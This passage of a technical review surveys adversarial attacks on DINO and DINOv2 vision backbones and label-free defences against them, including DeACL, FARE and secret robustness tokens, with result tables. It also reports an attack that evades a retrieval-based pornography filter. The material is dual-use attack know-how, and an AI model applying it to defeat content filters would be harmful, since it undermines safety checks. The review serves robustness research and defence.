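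The comparison also understates what an attacker with access to the head can do. An attacker who has both the backbone and the head can always run the feature attack too, so when that attack does more damage, it only means that the task attack was not the strongest available. This happened in segmentation on the ViT-B, where the score fell to 7.5 under the patch-token attack and 8.9 under the task attack, and on Imagenette, where DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.2% under the feature attack and 4.4% under the classification attack.

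Image retrieval, in which a system searches a collection for pictures of the same building, was just as easy to disrupt. On the easiest queries, the feature attack reduced the retrieval score of the DINOv2 ViT-S from 82.1 to 0.6 out of 100. The largest DINOv2 model's score fell slightly less, from 85.2 to 7.4. The study also disrupted captioning and question answering, but through SigLIP, an image encoder unrelated to DINO.

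The paper acknowledges that its attacks do not survive resizing or flipping. An attacker would therefore have to control the exact pixels that reach the backbone, which is harder if a service unpredictably rescales every upload. The experiments did not include attacks designed to withstand such changes.

### Other backbones and fine-tuned copies

An attacker may not know which backbone an application uses. In the same study, attacks computed on one backbone sometimes worked on another. This happened most often when the two had the same training method but different sizes, though the researchers found no clear pattern. First-generation DINO was among the easiest models to attack this way, but DINOv2 was harder.

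For example, they computed feature attacks on a ViT-B trained with iBOT, the method from which DINOv2 took its patch-level loss. They allowed more distortion than before, a root-mean-square change of about 6.4/255. Ordinary PGD on the iBOT features left a DINOv2 ViT-B with 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 90.5% on clean images. A method designed for transfer, which applies random transformations to parts of the image while computing the attack, reduced this to 39.2%. The same method reduced accuracy to 17.9% for a ViT-B trained with MSN and 13.5% for one trained with MAE, two other label-free methods. DINOv2 therefore resisted ordinary PGD partly because the attack was weak.

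Fine-tuning can also protect an application from attacks that use the public backbone. Pulfer and colleagues adapted DINOv2 to ImageNet classification, then attacked the adapted models using the original model's features. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers, gave little protection, and accuracy on Imagenette under attack was 10.4%. It was 92.4% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The attacker did not have the new weights, so a white-box attack on the fully fine-tuned model could still succeed.

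Arakelyan and colleagues reported a more worrying result: their backbone attack worked well whether or not the target's owner had retrained all the weights. They used different backbones and smaller datasets, and averaged the result over many models. Full fine-tuning is thus a plausible obstacle to attacks on DINOv2, but the protection may depend on how much the training changes the weights.

### Attacking attention as well as features

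Attention is another possible target for an attacker who does not know the task. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, looked for changes that redirect it. Let $A_{h,r,c}$ be the weight that patch $r$ gives to patch $c$ in attention head $h$ of the last layer. For an image with $n$ patches, their attack minimises the overlap between clean and attacked attention:

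$$\sum_h \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}(x)\, A_{h,r,c}(x+\delta)$$

The overlap is small when the attacked model ignores the patches it relied on before. Another version of the attack combines this objective with the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked embeddings.

The researchers tested DINOv2 on segmentation and depth estimation and compared their results with the task attacks of Kowalczuk and colleagues. They left out Kowalczuk and colleagues' feature attack on patch tokens, which the table includes because it is the more relevant comparison, as it needs no head either. All attacks have a budget of 8/255 and white-box access to the backbone, but only the task attack uses the head. Depth error is in metres, and higher values mean more damage. The segmentation scores are for ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes.

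| Attack | ViT-S, depth error | ViT-B, depth error | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.46 | 42 | 45 |
| Patch tokens (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Silva and colleagues) | 1.44 | 1.07 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Attention (Silva and colleagues) | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Attention and embeddings (Silva and colleagues) | 1.46 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
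| Task attack (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1 | 1 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that tasks involving fine spatial detail suffer more from attacks on attention than from attacks on embeddings. This holds for their own two attacks, but the simpler attack on patch tokens did about as well as the attention attack, using 20 steps instead of 250. For DINOv2, attacking attention therefore seems to add little to a well-chosen feature attack, and in segmentation there was hardly any accuracy left to remove.

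Depth estimation shows most clearly that knowing the head helps the attacker. The task attack caused nearly twice the error of any feature attack, probably because it could push all the depth estimates in the most harmful direction. A feature attack corrupts the features without controlling how the head turns them into depth estimates.

### Fake-image detectors with a secret head

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Trento, is the main evidence that DINOv2 might be harder to attack than other backbones. The study attacked detectors that distinguish real photographs from generated images. Each detector had a two-layer head on a frozen backbone, which was DINOv2, CLIP (which learns to match images with captions) or Swin (a transformer that processes images in local windows).

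The attacker knows the backbone and its weights but not the head. To make up for this, the attacker trains a substitute head on other real and generated images. The substitute places each image near one of two reference points, computed from the sentences "this image is real" and "this image is fake". If $v(x)$ is the position of image $x$, $t_y$ the point for its true class and $t_{1-y}$ the point for the other class, the attack solves

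$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|v(x+\delta)-t_y\|_2 - \|v(x+\delta)-t_{1-y}\|_2$$

A feature attack only moves the image's features away from their original values, but this objective also moves them towards a target. The researchers compared it with three other attacks: the uncentred feature attack of Arakelyan and colleagues, a version that attacks the output of a single trained layer, and white-box PGD through the real head. All four had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The success rate is the share of images that the detector classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

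| Attack | Knows the real head | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Substitute head | no | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Single trained layer | no | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Feature attack | no | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Keeping the head secret gave almost no protection on any of the three backbones, because the substitute head was nearly as useful to the attacker as the real one. In further tests on CLIP, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time whether the real head had one, two or three layers. Its success rate fell to 70% when the attacker had different training images and didn't know how the detector's developer had augmented the data. None of these further tests used DINOv2.

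A detector has only two possible answers, which helps explain the plain feature attack's low success rate. If an attack moves the features to an arbitrary place, a classifier with 1,000 classes will almost certainly be wrong, but a detector may still be right about half the time. The attack's success rates of 0.50 on CLIP and 0.51 on Swin are close to this level. These results are consistent with the attack's success on DINOv2 in tasks with more classes.

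DINOv2 also resisted attacks computed on CLIP and Swin, which succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin succeeded about 56% of the time, and attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. Similarly, in the iBOT experiment, a plain attack from another backbone did little damage to DINOv2. This resistance protects an application only while the attacker doesn't know or guess that DINOv2 is the backbone.

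### Do stable features or registers explain the result?

The white-box result is harder to reconcile with other work. Musso and colleagues attribute it to DINOv2's stable feature space and to its register tokens, the extra input vectors that remove unusually large patch tokens. They suggest that together these produce a smoother loss surface without the sharp gradients that PGD exploits. They did not test either part of the explanation.

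Registers are unlikely to be the cause. The first DINOv2 models had none, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) evaluated official models with and without them. The Trento paper does not say which version it used, but this probably makes little difference, because Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) found in *Robustness Tokens* that white-box PGD at 8/255 left every undefended DINOv2 model below 1% accuracy on ImageNet, with or without registers.

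DINOv2's training makes its features stable under cropping and masking, but the attacks in this section turned them far from their clean direction with pixel changes of at most 8/255. The argument about sharp gradients is also doubtful, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value and so takes the same size step on a gentle slope as on a steep one. A smooth surface usually makes the direction of that step more reliable.

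A narrower version of the explanation could still be true, in which DINOv2's features are easy to move overall but hard to move along the direction that separates real from generated images. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) found that DINOv2 detected generated videos less well with a frozen backbone than after end-to-end training. They suspected that its pretraining, which focuses on the content of images, suits forensic work poorly. The Trento researchers cite this study as the source of their DINOv2 detector, but they describe their backbone as frozen. Even if they did retrain it, that would not explain why an attacker with all the final weights failed on 38% of the images.

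Differences in the experiments do not fully explain the gap. The experiments here, those of Kowalczuk and colleagues and those in *Robustness Tokens* all limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255 and included an attacker who knew the backbone and the head. The other two studies report accuracy over all images instead of a success rate, but this cannot account for the gap. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0% for DINOv2 on three classification datasets, which means a success rate of 1.00 whatever the clean accuracy was.

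That leaves the task and the strength of the search. The Trento attack ran for 14 steps, compared with 20 and 30 in the other two studies, and the paper gives no step size. Fourteen steps were enough to defeat the CLIP and Swin detectors completely, so the DINOv2 detector may be somewhat harder to attack. But a white-box success rate of 0.62 is only a lower limit on the detector's vulnerability, and it is at least as likely that the search stopped too early as that the backbone is robust. Running the same white-box attack for several hundred steps, with several random starting points, would help distinguish between these explanations.

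## Retraining the backbone to resist attack, without labels

When Rando and colleagues adversarially trained only the head of a DINO classifier, the defence failed at larger attack budgets. The obvious next step is to retrain the backbone itself on attacked images. But standard adversarial training needs labels, and it would fit the backbone to one task, when the backbone is valuable because it serves many. Two methods, DeACL and FARE, avoid both problems by using the original backbone's output in place of a label. Researchers have applied both methods to DINO and made it much harder to disrupt with feature attacks. Task attacks are harder to stop, and the evidence on them is mixed.

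### The original backbone as a teacher

Both methods start with two copies of the pretrained backbone. One copy, $\phi$, stays frozen and supplies the targets. The other, $\phi_R$, learns to give nearly the same features as $\phi$ on clean images and to keep them stable under attack.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) for the CLIP image encoder. It has a single objective:

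$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_R(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the change to an image that moves its features furthest from the original backbone's features for the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. No change is also allowed, so the same loss limits how far the clean features can drift. If the loss on an image is $\ell$, its clean features and all its attacked features lie within $\sqrt{\ell}$ of the original clean features. Heads trained on the original backbone should therefore keep working.

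DeACL (Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning) is older. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, used two terms, both based on cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{DeACL}}(x) = -\cos\big(\phi_R(x), \phi(x)\big) - 2\cos\big(\phi_R(x'), \phi_R(x)\big)$$

The left term keeps clean features pointing in their original direction. The right term, which has twice the weight, pulls the features of an attacked image $x'$ towards those of the clean image. The trainer finds $x'$ by running five steps of PGD on $\phi_R$ to move the image's features away from the target $\phi(x)$.

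FARE thus matches attacked features directly to the original model's features, whereas DeACL matches them to the new model's own clean features, which may have moved away from the original's. Zhang and colleagues also tried matching directly to the original features, using cosine similarity, and found that it worked less well. DeACL's cosine terms also don't penalise changes in feature magnitude, which could disrupt an existing head that computes $Wz + b$ with a fixed $b$. FARE does penalise these changes, so it is the safer choice for replacing the backbone without changing anything else.

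### Why not train this way from the start?

An alternative is to build attacks into label-free training from the beginning. For DINO, this could mean replacing the loss for each pair of views with its worst case:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} H\big(P_t(x), P_s(x'+\delta)\big)$$

The student would then have to match the teacher even on the most misleading version of its crop. The difficulty is the training time. As a rough illustration, Zhang and colleagues suppose that label-free training needs 10 times as many iterations as supervised training, and that adversarial training makes each iteration 7 times slower. Doing both at once would then take 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, while doing one after the other would take 17 times as long. Meta has already done the first stage, the label-free training, for anyone who downloads DINO.

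The next table compares DeACL with three earlier methods that add attacks to SimCLR, a contrastive method, from the start. All four trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attacks had white-box access and a budget of 8/255, and each backbone had a linear head trained on clean images. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks. The last column shows training days multiplied by the number of graphics cards.

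| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.9% | 39.5% | 23.4% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 80.2% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 0.45 |

DeACL took the least compute to train and was the most robust. AutoAttack lowered every score more than PGD did, by an extra 16 points for RoCL, so testing with PGD alone can seriously overstate robustness. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained with labels scored 46.2% under AutoAttack, only slightly better than DeACL, so labels were not essential for a robust backbone in this setting. DeACL was also a better starting point for labelled training. Adversarially training the whole network with labels raised its score to 50.4%.

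Some of these experiments suggest that training DINO adversarially from the start would be difficult as well as requiring a lot of compute. DINO relies on strong random crops and colour changes. When Zhang and colleagues used strong augmentation of this kind for both clean and attacked images in the adversarial stage, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.3% to 6.9%. In a separate test, adding a contrastive term to prevent collapse lowered accuracy from 45.3% to 34.2%. A two-stage method can use strong augmentation and protection against collapse when learning the features, then drop both when making them robust.

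Adversarial training without labels could in principle work for the DINO family. Gowal and colleagues built such a scheme on BYOL, which, like DINO, has a student and a teacher. DeACL, a two-stage method, reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack when it started from a BYOL model. All the figures here come from a small convolutional network and thumbnail photographs, so they are at best a rough guide to a transformer with 85 million parameters.

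### The 2024 benchmark

In 2024, Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether DeACL would protect a DINO backbone on several tasks. They fine-tuned a DINO ViT-B/16 for 100 passes over ImageNet, using attacks of up to 4/255, and then trained a new linear head for each task on clean images. They compared the result with the original DINO model and two DINOv2 models, all without a defence.

Every test attack was white-box, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. Besides the feature attack, the researchers ran a task attack for each task, using PGD for classification, SegPGD for segmentation, and PGD on the depth loss for depth estimation. SegPGD first gives more weight to the pixels that the model still labels correctly, then gradually increases the weight on the others.

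The table shows the results for DINO ViT-B/16, with accuracy for classification, overlap for segmentation and error in metres for depth.

| Task and dataset | Original, clean | Original, feature attack | Original, task attack | DeACL, clean | DeACL, feature attack | DeACL, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 3% |
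| Classification, STL10 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 27 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 14 | 1 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 45 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 31 | 3 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 56 | 6 | 0 | 51 | 30 | 2 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

DeACL defends much better against the feature attack than against the task attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the feature attack from 1% to 73%, but accuracy under the task attack was only 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The pattern was the same in segmentation. On Cityscapes, the defended model scored slightly lower than the original under the task attack, and its score on clean images fell by a fifth. In depth estimation, DeACL removed more than half of the extra error caused by the feature attack but hardly any of that caused by the task attack.

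Resistance to the feature attack rose over roughly the first 10 passes through the data and then levelled off. Resistance to task attacks barely changed during training, except on STL10, a ten-class set of photographs taken from ImageNet, where it improved over the first 20 passes.

The undefended DINOv2 models did no better than undefended DINO under task attacks. Each cell below gives the clean result, then the results under the feature attack and the task attack.

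| Task and dataset | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94% / 1% / 0% | 98% / 4% / 0% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 82% / 0% / 0% | 86% / 0% / 0% |
| Classification, STL10 | 98% / 6% / 0% | 99% / 20% / 0% |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 42 / 1 / 1 | 45 / 0 / 1 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 65 / 2 / 1 | 68 / 3 / 0 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 83 / 0 / 1 | 83 / 0 / 1 |
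| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.49 / 1.54 / 2.60 | 0.46 / 1.29 / 2.74 |

DINOv2 is much better than DINO at segmentation and depth estimation on clean images, but it lost all of this advantage under the task attacks. Its depth errors under attack were about 50% larger than DINO's. The benchmark applied DeACL only to DINO, so it doesn't show whether the method would work better on DINOv2.

### How a small shift in the features causes an error

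A simple calculation shows how a model can resist feature attacks and still fail under task attacks. Suppose that the clean features $z$ and the attacked features $z'$ both have length 1 and that their cosine similarity is 0.95. The distance between them is

$$\|z - z'\|_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

A defence that keeps the similarity at 0.95 can still fail. If the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one is only 0.2 away from $z$, a shift of 0.32 straight towards it changes the predicted class.

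Whether a shift in the features causes an error depends heavily on its direction. The class token of a ViT-B has 768 numbers, so a shift of length 0.32 in a random direction would typically move the features only about $0.32/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.011$ towards the boundary. The feature attack maximises the length of the shift without regard to the boundary, so most of that shift may be harmless to a given head. The task attack follows the gradient of the head's error, so it can find a shorter shift that points towards the boundary. To rule out an error in this example, the defence would have to keep the cosine similarity above 0.98 for every change within the budget.

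Resisting feature attacks would be enough if the largest shift an attacker could cause in the features were smaller than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. In the benchmark, DeACL evidently reduced the shift, but not enough. A linear head trained on clean images can make this worse, because its training does not encourage it to place boundaries far from the features in the directions an attacker can still shift them.

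Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that defend against several types of perturbation at once. But their two attacks allow exactly the same changes to the image and differ only in what they search for, so the feature attack could also have produced the harmful images that the task attack found. Their other suggestion, adversarial training for each intended task, addresses this difference more directly, but it would require labels again and weaken the case for one shared backbone.

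### Whether the method or the test was at fault

The original DeACL study reported far higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54.0% under a PGD task attack of the same size. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The original study used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, adversarial training and testing, while their own backbone had been trained only on ImageNet. The better result on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, fits this explanation.

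It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two studies also differ in their attack budgets. The original DeACL experiments trained and tested at 8/255, whereas the DINO model was trained at 4/255 and tested at 8/255. The training attacks are also described differently. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe them as computed on the original pretrained encoder, which would make them fixed transfer attacks like those the Zurich group used to train its heads, whereas Zhang and colleagues computed them on the model as it changed. The DINO model's 73% under a white-box feature attack suggests that its training attacks were also updated as it changed, since training against a fixed model seldom gives that much protection.

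Label-free retraining can stop some task attacks on CLIP, even on unfamiliar data. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained a CLIP ViT-L/14 with FARE, using ImageNet images without their labels. This took two passes through the data with a ten-step attack, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They then classified images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, and attacked this classifier using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The attacks were white-box and ran for 100 steps with each of two losses. Every attack reduced the original CLIP's accuracy to about 0%.

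| Test data | FARE at 2/255: clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | FARE at 4/255: clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 60.3% | 25.9% | 77.7% | 57.3% | 34.6% |
| STL10 | 98.5% | 90.1% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 89.6% | 74.4% |
| Mean of 13 datasets other than ImageNet | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

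The model trained at 4/255 kept 34.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of that size, although it had never trained on CIFAR-10. A model can therefore gain some robustness to task attacks without training on the task's data. But the attack budget matters a lot. The model trained at 2/255 lost more than half of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack grew to 4/255. A similar loss probably explains part of DINO's collapse at twice its training budget, but the CLIP model did not fall to near zero. The rest may come from the larger absolute budget, the different loss or the different backbone. Testing the DeACL model at 4/255 would separate the effect of the budget from those of the loss and backbone.

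In the same study, training with labels improved robustness only on the labelled dataset and lowered clean accuracy on the others. TeCoA, an adversarial training method for CLIP that uses the ImageNet labels, reached 44.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, 11 points higher than FARE. On the other 13 datasets, the two methods were almost equally robust (31.9% for TeCoA and 32.4% for FARE), but TeCoA's clean accuracy was about seven points lower.

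### Robust DINO models as measures of similarity

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE to a DINO ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14, training on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. They call the results the first adversarially robust DINO models, although the DeACL version of DINO had appeared the year before.

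Their main test asks which of two images is more similar to a reference image, and counts an answer as correct if it matches human judgement. The model compares class tokens. Let $u$ be the features of the reference image and $v_1$ and $v_2$ those of the two candidates, all scaled to length 1. The model chooses the first candidate if

$$u \cdot v_1 > u \cdot v_2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad u \cdot (v_1 - v_2) > 0$$

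The attacker alters the reference image to reverse the choice by pushing $u$ in the direction $v_2 - v_1$. This is a task attack because it targets a particular answer and has a definite direction.

NIGHTS contains detailed synthetic images that differ in attributes such as pose, colour and number of objects, while BAPPS contains small photo patches with various distortions. The attacks in the table use white-box APGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

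| Model | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.1% |
| DINOv2 with FARE | 88.4% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 18.4% |

Both robust models matched human judgements more often than the originals did, even on clean images, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. DINO gained only 0.7 points on NIGHTS, but DINOv2 gained 6.3 on BAPPS. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, leaving those more closely related to what people see. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the benefit may be specific to similarity judgements.

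Guessing would be right 50% of the time on these benchmarks. Accuracy of about 70% under attack on NIGHTS is a real improvement, but it is a smaller margin over guessing than the same figure would be with ten classes. On BAPPS, both robust models still did worse than guessing under attack. The protection on NIGHTS extended to a kind of attack not used in training, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) rather than the change to each pixel. Under this attack, retraining raised accuracy from 1.3% to 73.2% for DINO and from 0.0% to 65.7% for DINOv2.

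A user can also adapt a robust DINO model without losing its robustness. After low-rank fine-tuning on human judgements from NIGHTS, with no attacks in the training data, the robust model scored 95.0% on clean images and 78.2% under attack at 4/255. The original DINO scored 94.5% and 3.6% after the same fine-tuning.

In image retrieval, FARE again traded some clean performance for robustness. On medium-difficulty queries from a set of Paris landmarks, it lowered DINO's clean retrieval score from 63.5 to 57.5 out of 100. Under a feature attack at 4/255, the original model's score fell to 4.8, while the FARE-trained model's fell only to 54.0.

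Another experiment used retrieval to filter out pornographic images. The system gave each image the class of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection, which the attacker could not see. The attacker knew the backbone and moved the features of an explicit image towards those of 16 harmless ones, with a budget of 8/255 and 200 steps. Under this attack, the original DINO still recognised 12.7% of the explicit images and the robust version recognised 67.1%, although the budget was twice the one used in its training. But on unaltered images, the robust model classified 12.0% of the explicit images as safe, compared with 2.8% for the original. A filter that mostly receives ordinary uploads could therefore let more explicit images through with the robust model.

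These attacks target similarity between images. Croce and colleagues did not attack a classification, segmentation or depth head on their DINO models, but they did attack classifiers built on CLIP. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained with FARE at 4/255 scored 61.2% on clean ImageNet images and 20.0% under white-box APGD at the same budget. This result is probably the best available guide to how a robust DINO of the same size would perform as a classifier, and it is much less encouraging than the similarity results. A simple, direct test would be to train a linear head on the robust DINO backbone and attack the two together at 4/255.

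## Secret extra tokens as a defence for DINOv2

DeACL and FARE retrain every weight in the backbone, whereas *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer et al., 2024) leaves DINOv2's weights unchanged and trains only ten extra vectors. The network receives these vectors, or tokens, along with every image, and whoever deploys the model keeps them secret. Against attacks crafted on the public version of a DINOv2 ViT-B, adding the tokens raised accuracy from 0.0% to 50.0%. It is still unclear how well they work against an attacker who has the tokens or can imitate them.

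### How ten vectors change the features

A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so it can take in extra tokens without any new weights. DINOv2's registers are also extra tokens, but Meta trained them together with the backbone, whereas the Geneva group added their tokens to a model that was already trained.

Let $r$ be the extra tokens and $f([r,x])$ the features of image $x$ when the tokens are present. Training looks for the tokens that maximise

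$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),\, f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r,x_{adv}]),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The left term keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones, so that existing heads still work. The right term pulls the features of an attacked image $x_{adv}$ back to those of the clean image. Only the class token and patch tokens count as features, and the outputs for the extra tokens are discarded.

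The objective resembles DeACL's, but DeACL recomputes its attacks as the model changes, whereas here $x_{adv}$ always comes from the original model without the tokens. The tokens are therefore never trained on attacks computed with them in place.

The tokens affect the image through attention. Suppose that in the first layer a patch gives a share $\beta$ of its attention to the extra tokens. For a single attention head, the output for that patch changes from $o$ to

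$$o' = (1-\beta)\,o + \beta\,u,$$

where $u$ is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The tokens dilute the information from the image and add a learned correction. Because $\beta$ and $u$ depend on the patch, attacked patches can receive a different correction from clean ones. By the later layers, the extra tokens have absorbed information from the image themselves, and their effect is harder to describe.

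### Training and its cost

Each training step uses eight ImageNet images. The trainer runs 30 steps of PGD on the unprotected model to turn the features away from their clean direction. The attack has a budget of 8/255 and the same limit on average distortion (40 decibels) as the group's task-agnostic study. The trainer then computes the features of the clean and attacked images with the tokens added, compares them with the original features and updates the tokens.

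Training levelled off after about 200 updates, or 1,600 images. Each attack took 30 gradients and each update took one more, so training needed 30 × 200 + 200 = 6,200 gradient computations on batches of eight, or about 50,000 on single images. By the same count, the FARE training of CLIP described above needed about 28 million. Most of the saving comes from computing fewer gradients, since each one must still be backpropagated through the whole backbone to reach the tokens. For a ViT-B, the ten tokens of length 768 give only 7,680 trainable parameters.

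### Results by model size

The researchers tested DINOv2 in four sizes, with and without registers. They trained separate linear heads for the original and protected versions of each model. Each table cell gives the result without the secret tokens, then with them. Accuracy is for ImageNet, the segmentation score is for ADE20K, and similarity is the cosine between attacked and clean features. The attacks used a budget of 8/255 and full access to the public model, but did not use the secret tokens.

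| DINOv2 model | Clean accuracy | Similarity, feature attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Segmentation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.0% → 78.5% | 0.09 → 0.93 | 0.0% → 31.9% | 0.5% → 29.5% | 2.8 → 24.6 |
| ViT-B | 83.4% → 83.1% | 0.05 → 0.92 | 0.0% → 50.0% | 0.9% → 46.4% | 3.1 → 23.4 |
| ViT-L | 85.5% → 84.2% | 0.06 → 0.89 | 0.3% → 62.9% | 1.8% → 60.1% | 4.5 → 21.2 |
| ViT-g | 85.2% → 85.6% | 0.12 → 0.89 | 0.3% → 63.1% | – | 4.7 → 23.3 |
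| ViT-S, registers | 79.8% → 79.2% | 0.01 → 0.93 | 0.0% → 30.5% | 0.3% → 24.2% | 2.1 → 22.7 |
| ViT-B, registers | 83.7% → 83.1% | 0.03 → 0.92 | 0.1% → 49.7% | 0.8% → 43.0% | 3.0 → 25.9 |
| ViT-L, registers | 86.1% → 85.9% | 0.03 → 0.83 | 0.6% → 58.7% | 1.9% → 59.6% | 4.6 → 16.2 |
| ViT-g, registers | 86.3% → 86.1% | 0.08 → 0.90 | 0.9% → 69.9% | – | 4.2 → 25.7 |

On clean images, the tokens lowered accuracy by half a point on average and slightly raised the segmentation score. Under attack, larger models gained more from the tokens in classification, but not in segmentation. All the protected models lost at least a third of their clean segmentation score when attacked. Registers made no consistent difference, with or without the defence.

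High similarity does not guarantee high accuracy. The protected ViT-S had a similarity of 0.93 but classified only 31.9% of attacked images correctly, while the ViT-L with registers had a similarity of 0.83 and an accuracy of 58.7%. As with DeACL, accuracy depends on the direction of the remaining shift as well as its size.

The AutoAttack results are weaker support for the defence than they appear, because the suite's strength comes from searching the model it attacks, and the researchers ran it on the original DINOv2 without the tokens. The results show that the tokens also work against images from a different attack algorithm, but not that they would withstand a thorough search of the protected model.

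*Building Trustworthy Vision Transformers*, a course report by Yale students Gani, Phanse and Srikanth, reproduced the main result on 5,005 ImageNet images using an adapted version of the Geneva group's code. Against PGD attacks computed on the unprotected model, ten tokens raised the accuracy of a DINOv2 ViT-B from 0.8% to 45.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. Accuracy under attack was 42.3% with one token and 46.6% with twenty.

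They also tested the protected ViT-B with the head trained on the original backbone. It scored 42.5% under attack, less than three points below its score with a retrained head, so the tokens can be added to an existing application without retraining its head. The students trained tokens for DINOv3 too, but reported only how the training loss changed, so the method's effect on DINOv3's accuracy under attack is unknown.

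The method isn't specific to models trained without labels. The Geneva group also trained tokens for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and for DeiT III, a ViT trained with labels. On the base-size models, the tokens raised similarity under the training attack from −0.02 to 0.86 for OpenCLIP and from 0.16 to 0.74 for DeiT III.

### Massive activations

The Geneva group suggest that the attacks work partly by disturbing a few unusually large values inside the network. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some internal values in language models were as much as 100,000 times larger than others. These massive activations hardly change with the input, so they work like constant bias terms. They also draw the model's attention to the tokens that contain them.

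To look for a similar effect in image models, the Geneva researchers plotted the largest activation in each layer of three ViT-L models for one image and its attacked version. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the attack made the massive activations much smaller. In DeiT III, it made the largest activations slightly larger, mainly in the last few layers. Adding the tokens returned DINOv2's values to normal but seemed to push OpenCLIP's above normal.

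This is weak evidence of causation because it comes from one image per model. The tokens were trained to restore the clean features, so the normal activations may be a by-product of that training. Smaller models don't have massive activations, yet the attacks defeated them completely and the tokens still helped.

The results with registers also raise doubts. Darcet and colleagues found that registers take over the role of the unusually large patch tokens in big DINOv2 models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found that, in DINOv2 ViT-L, a single constructed token could approximate the combined effect of four registers on the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.834. It suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations. If attacks depended on disturbing these values in the patch tokens, moving them into registers should have made the attacks less effective.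 Yet the unprotected ViT-L scored below 1% under PGD both with and without registers. An attack might still be able to change the values in the registers, however.

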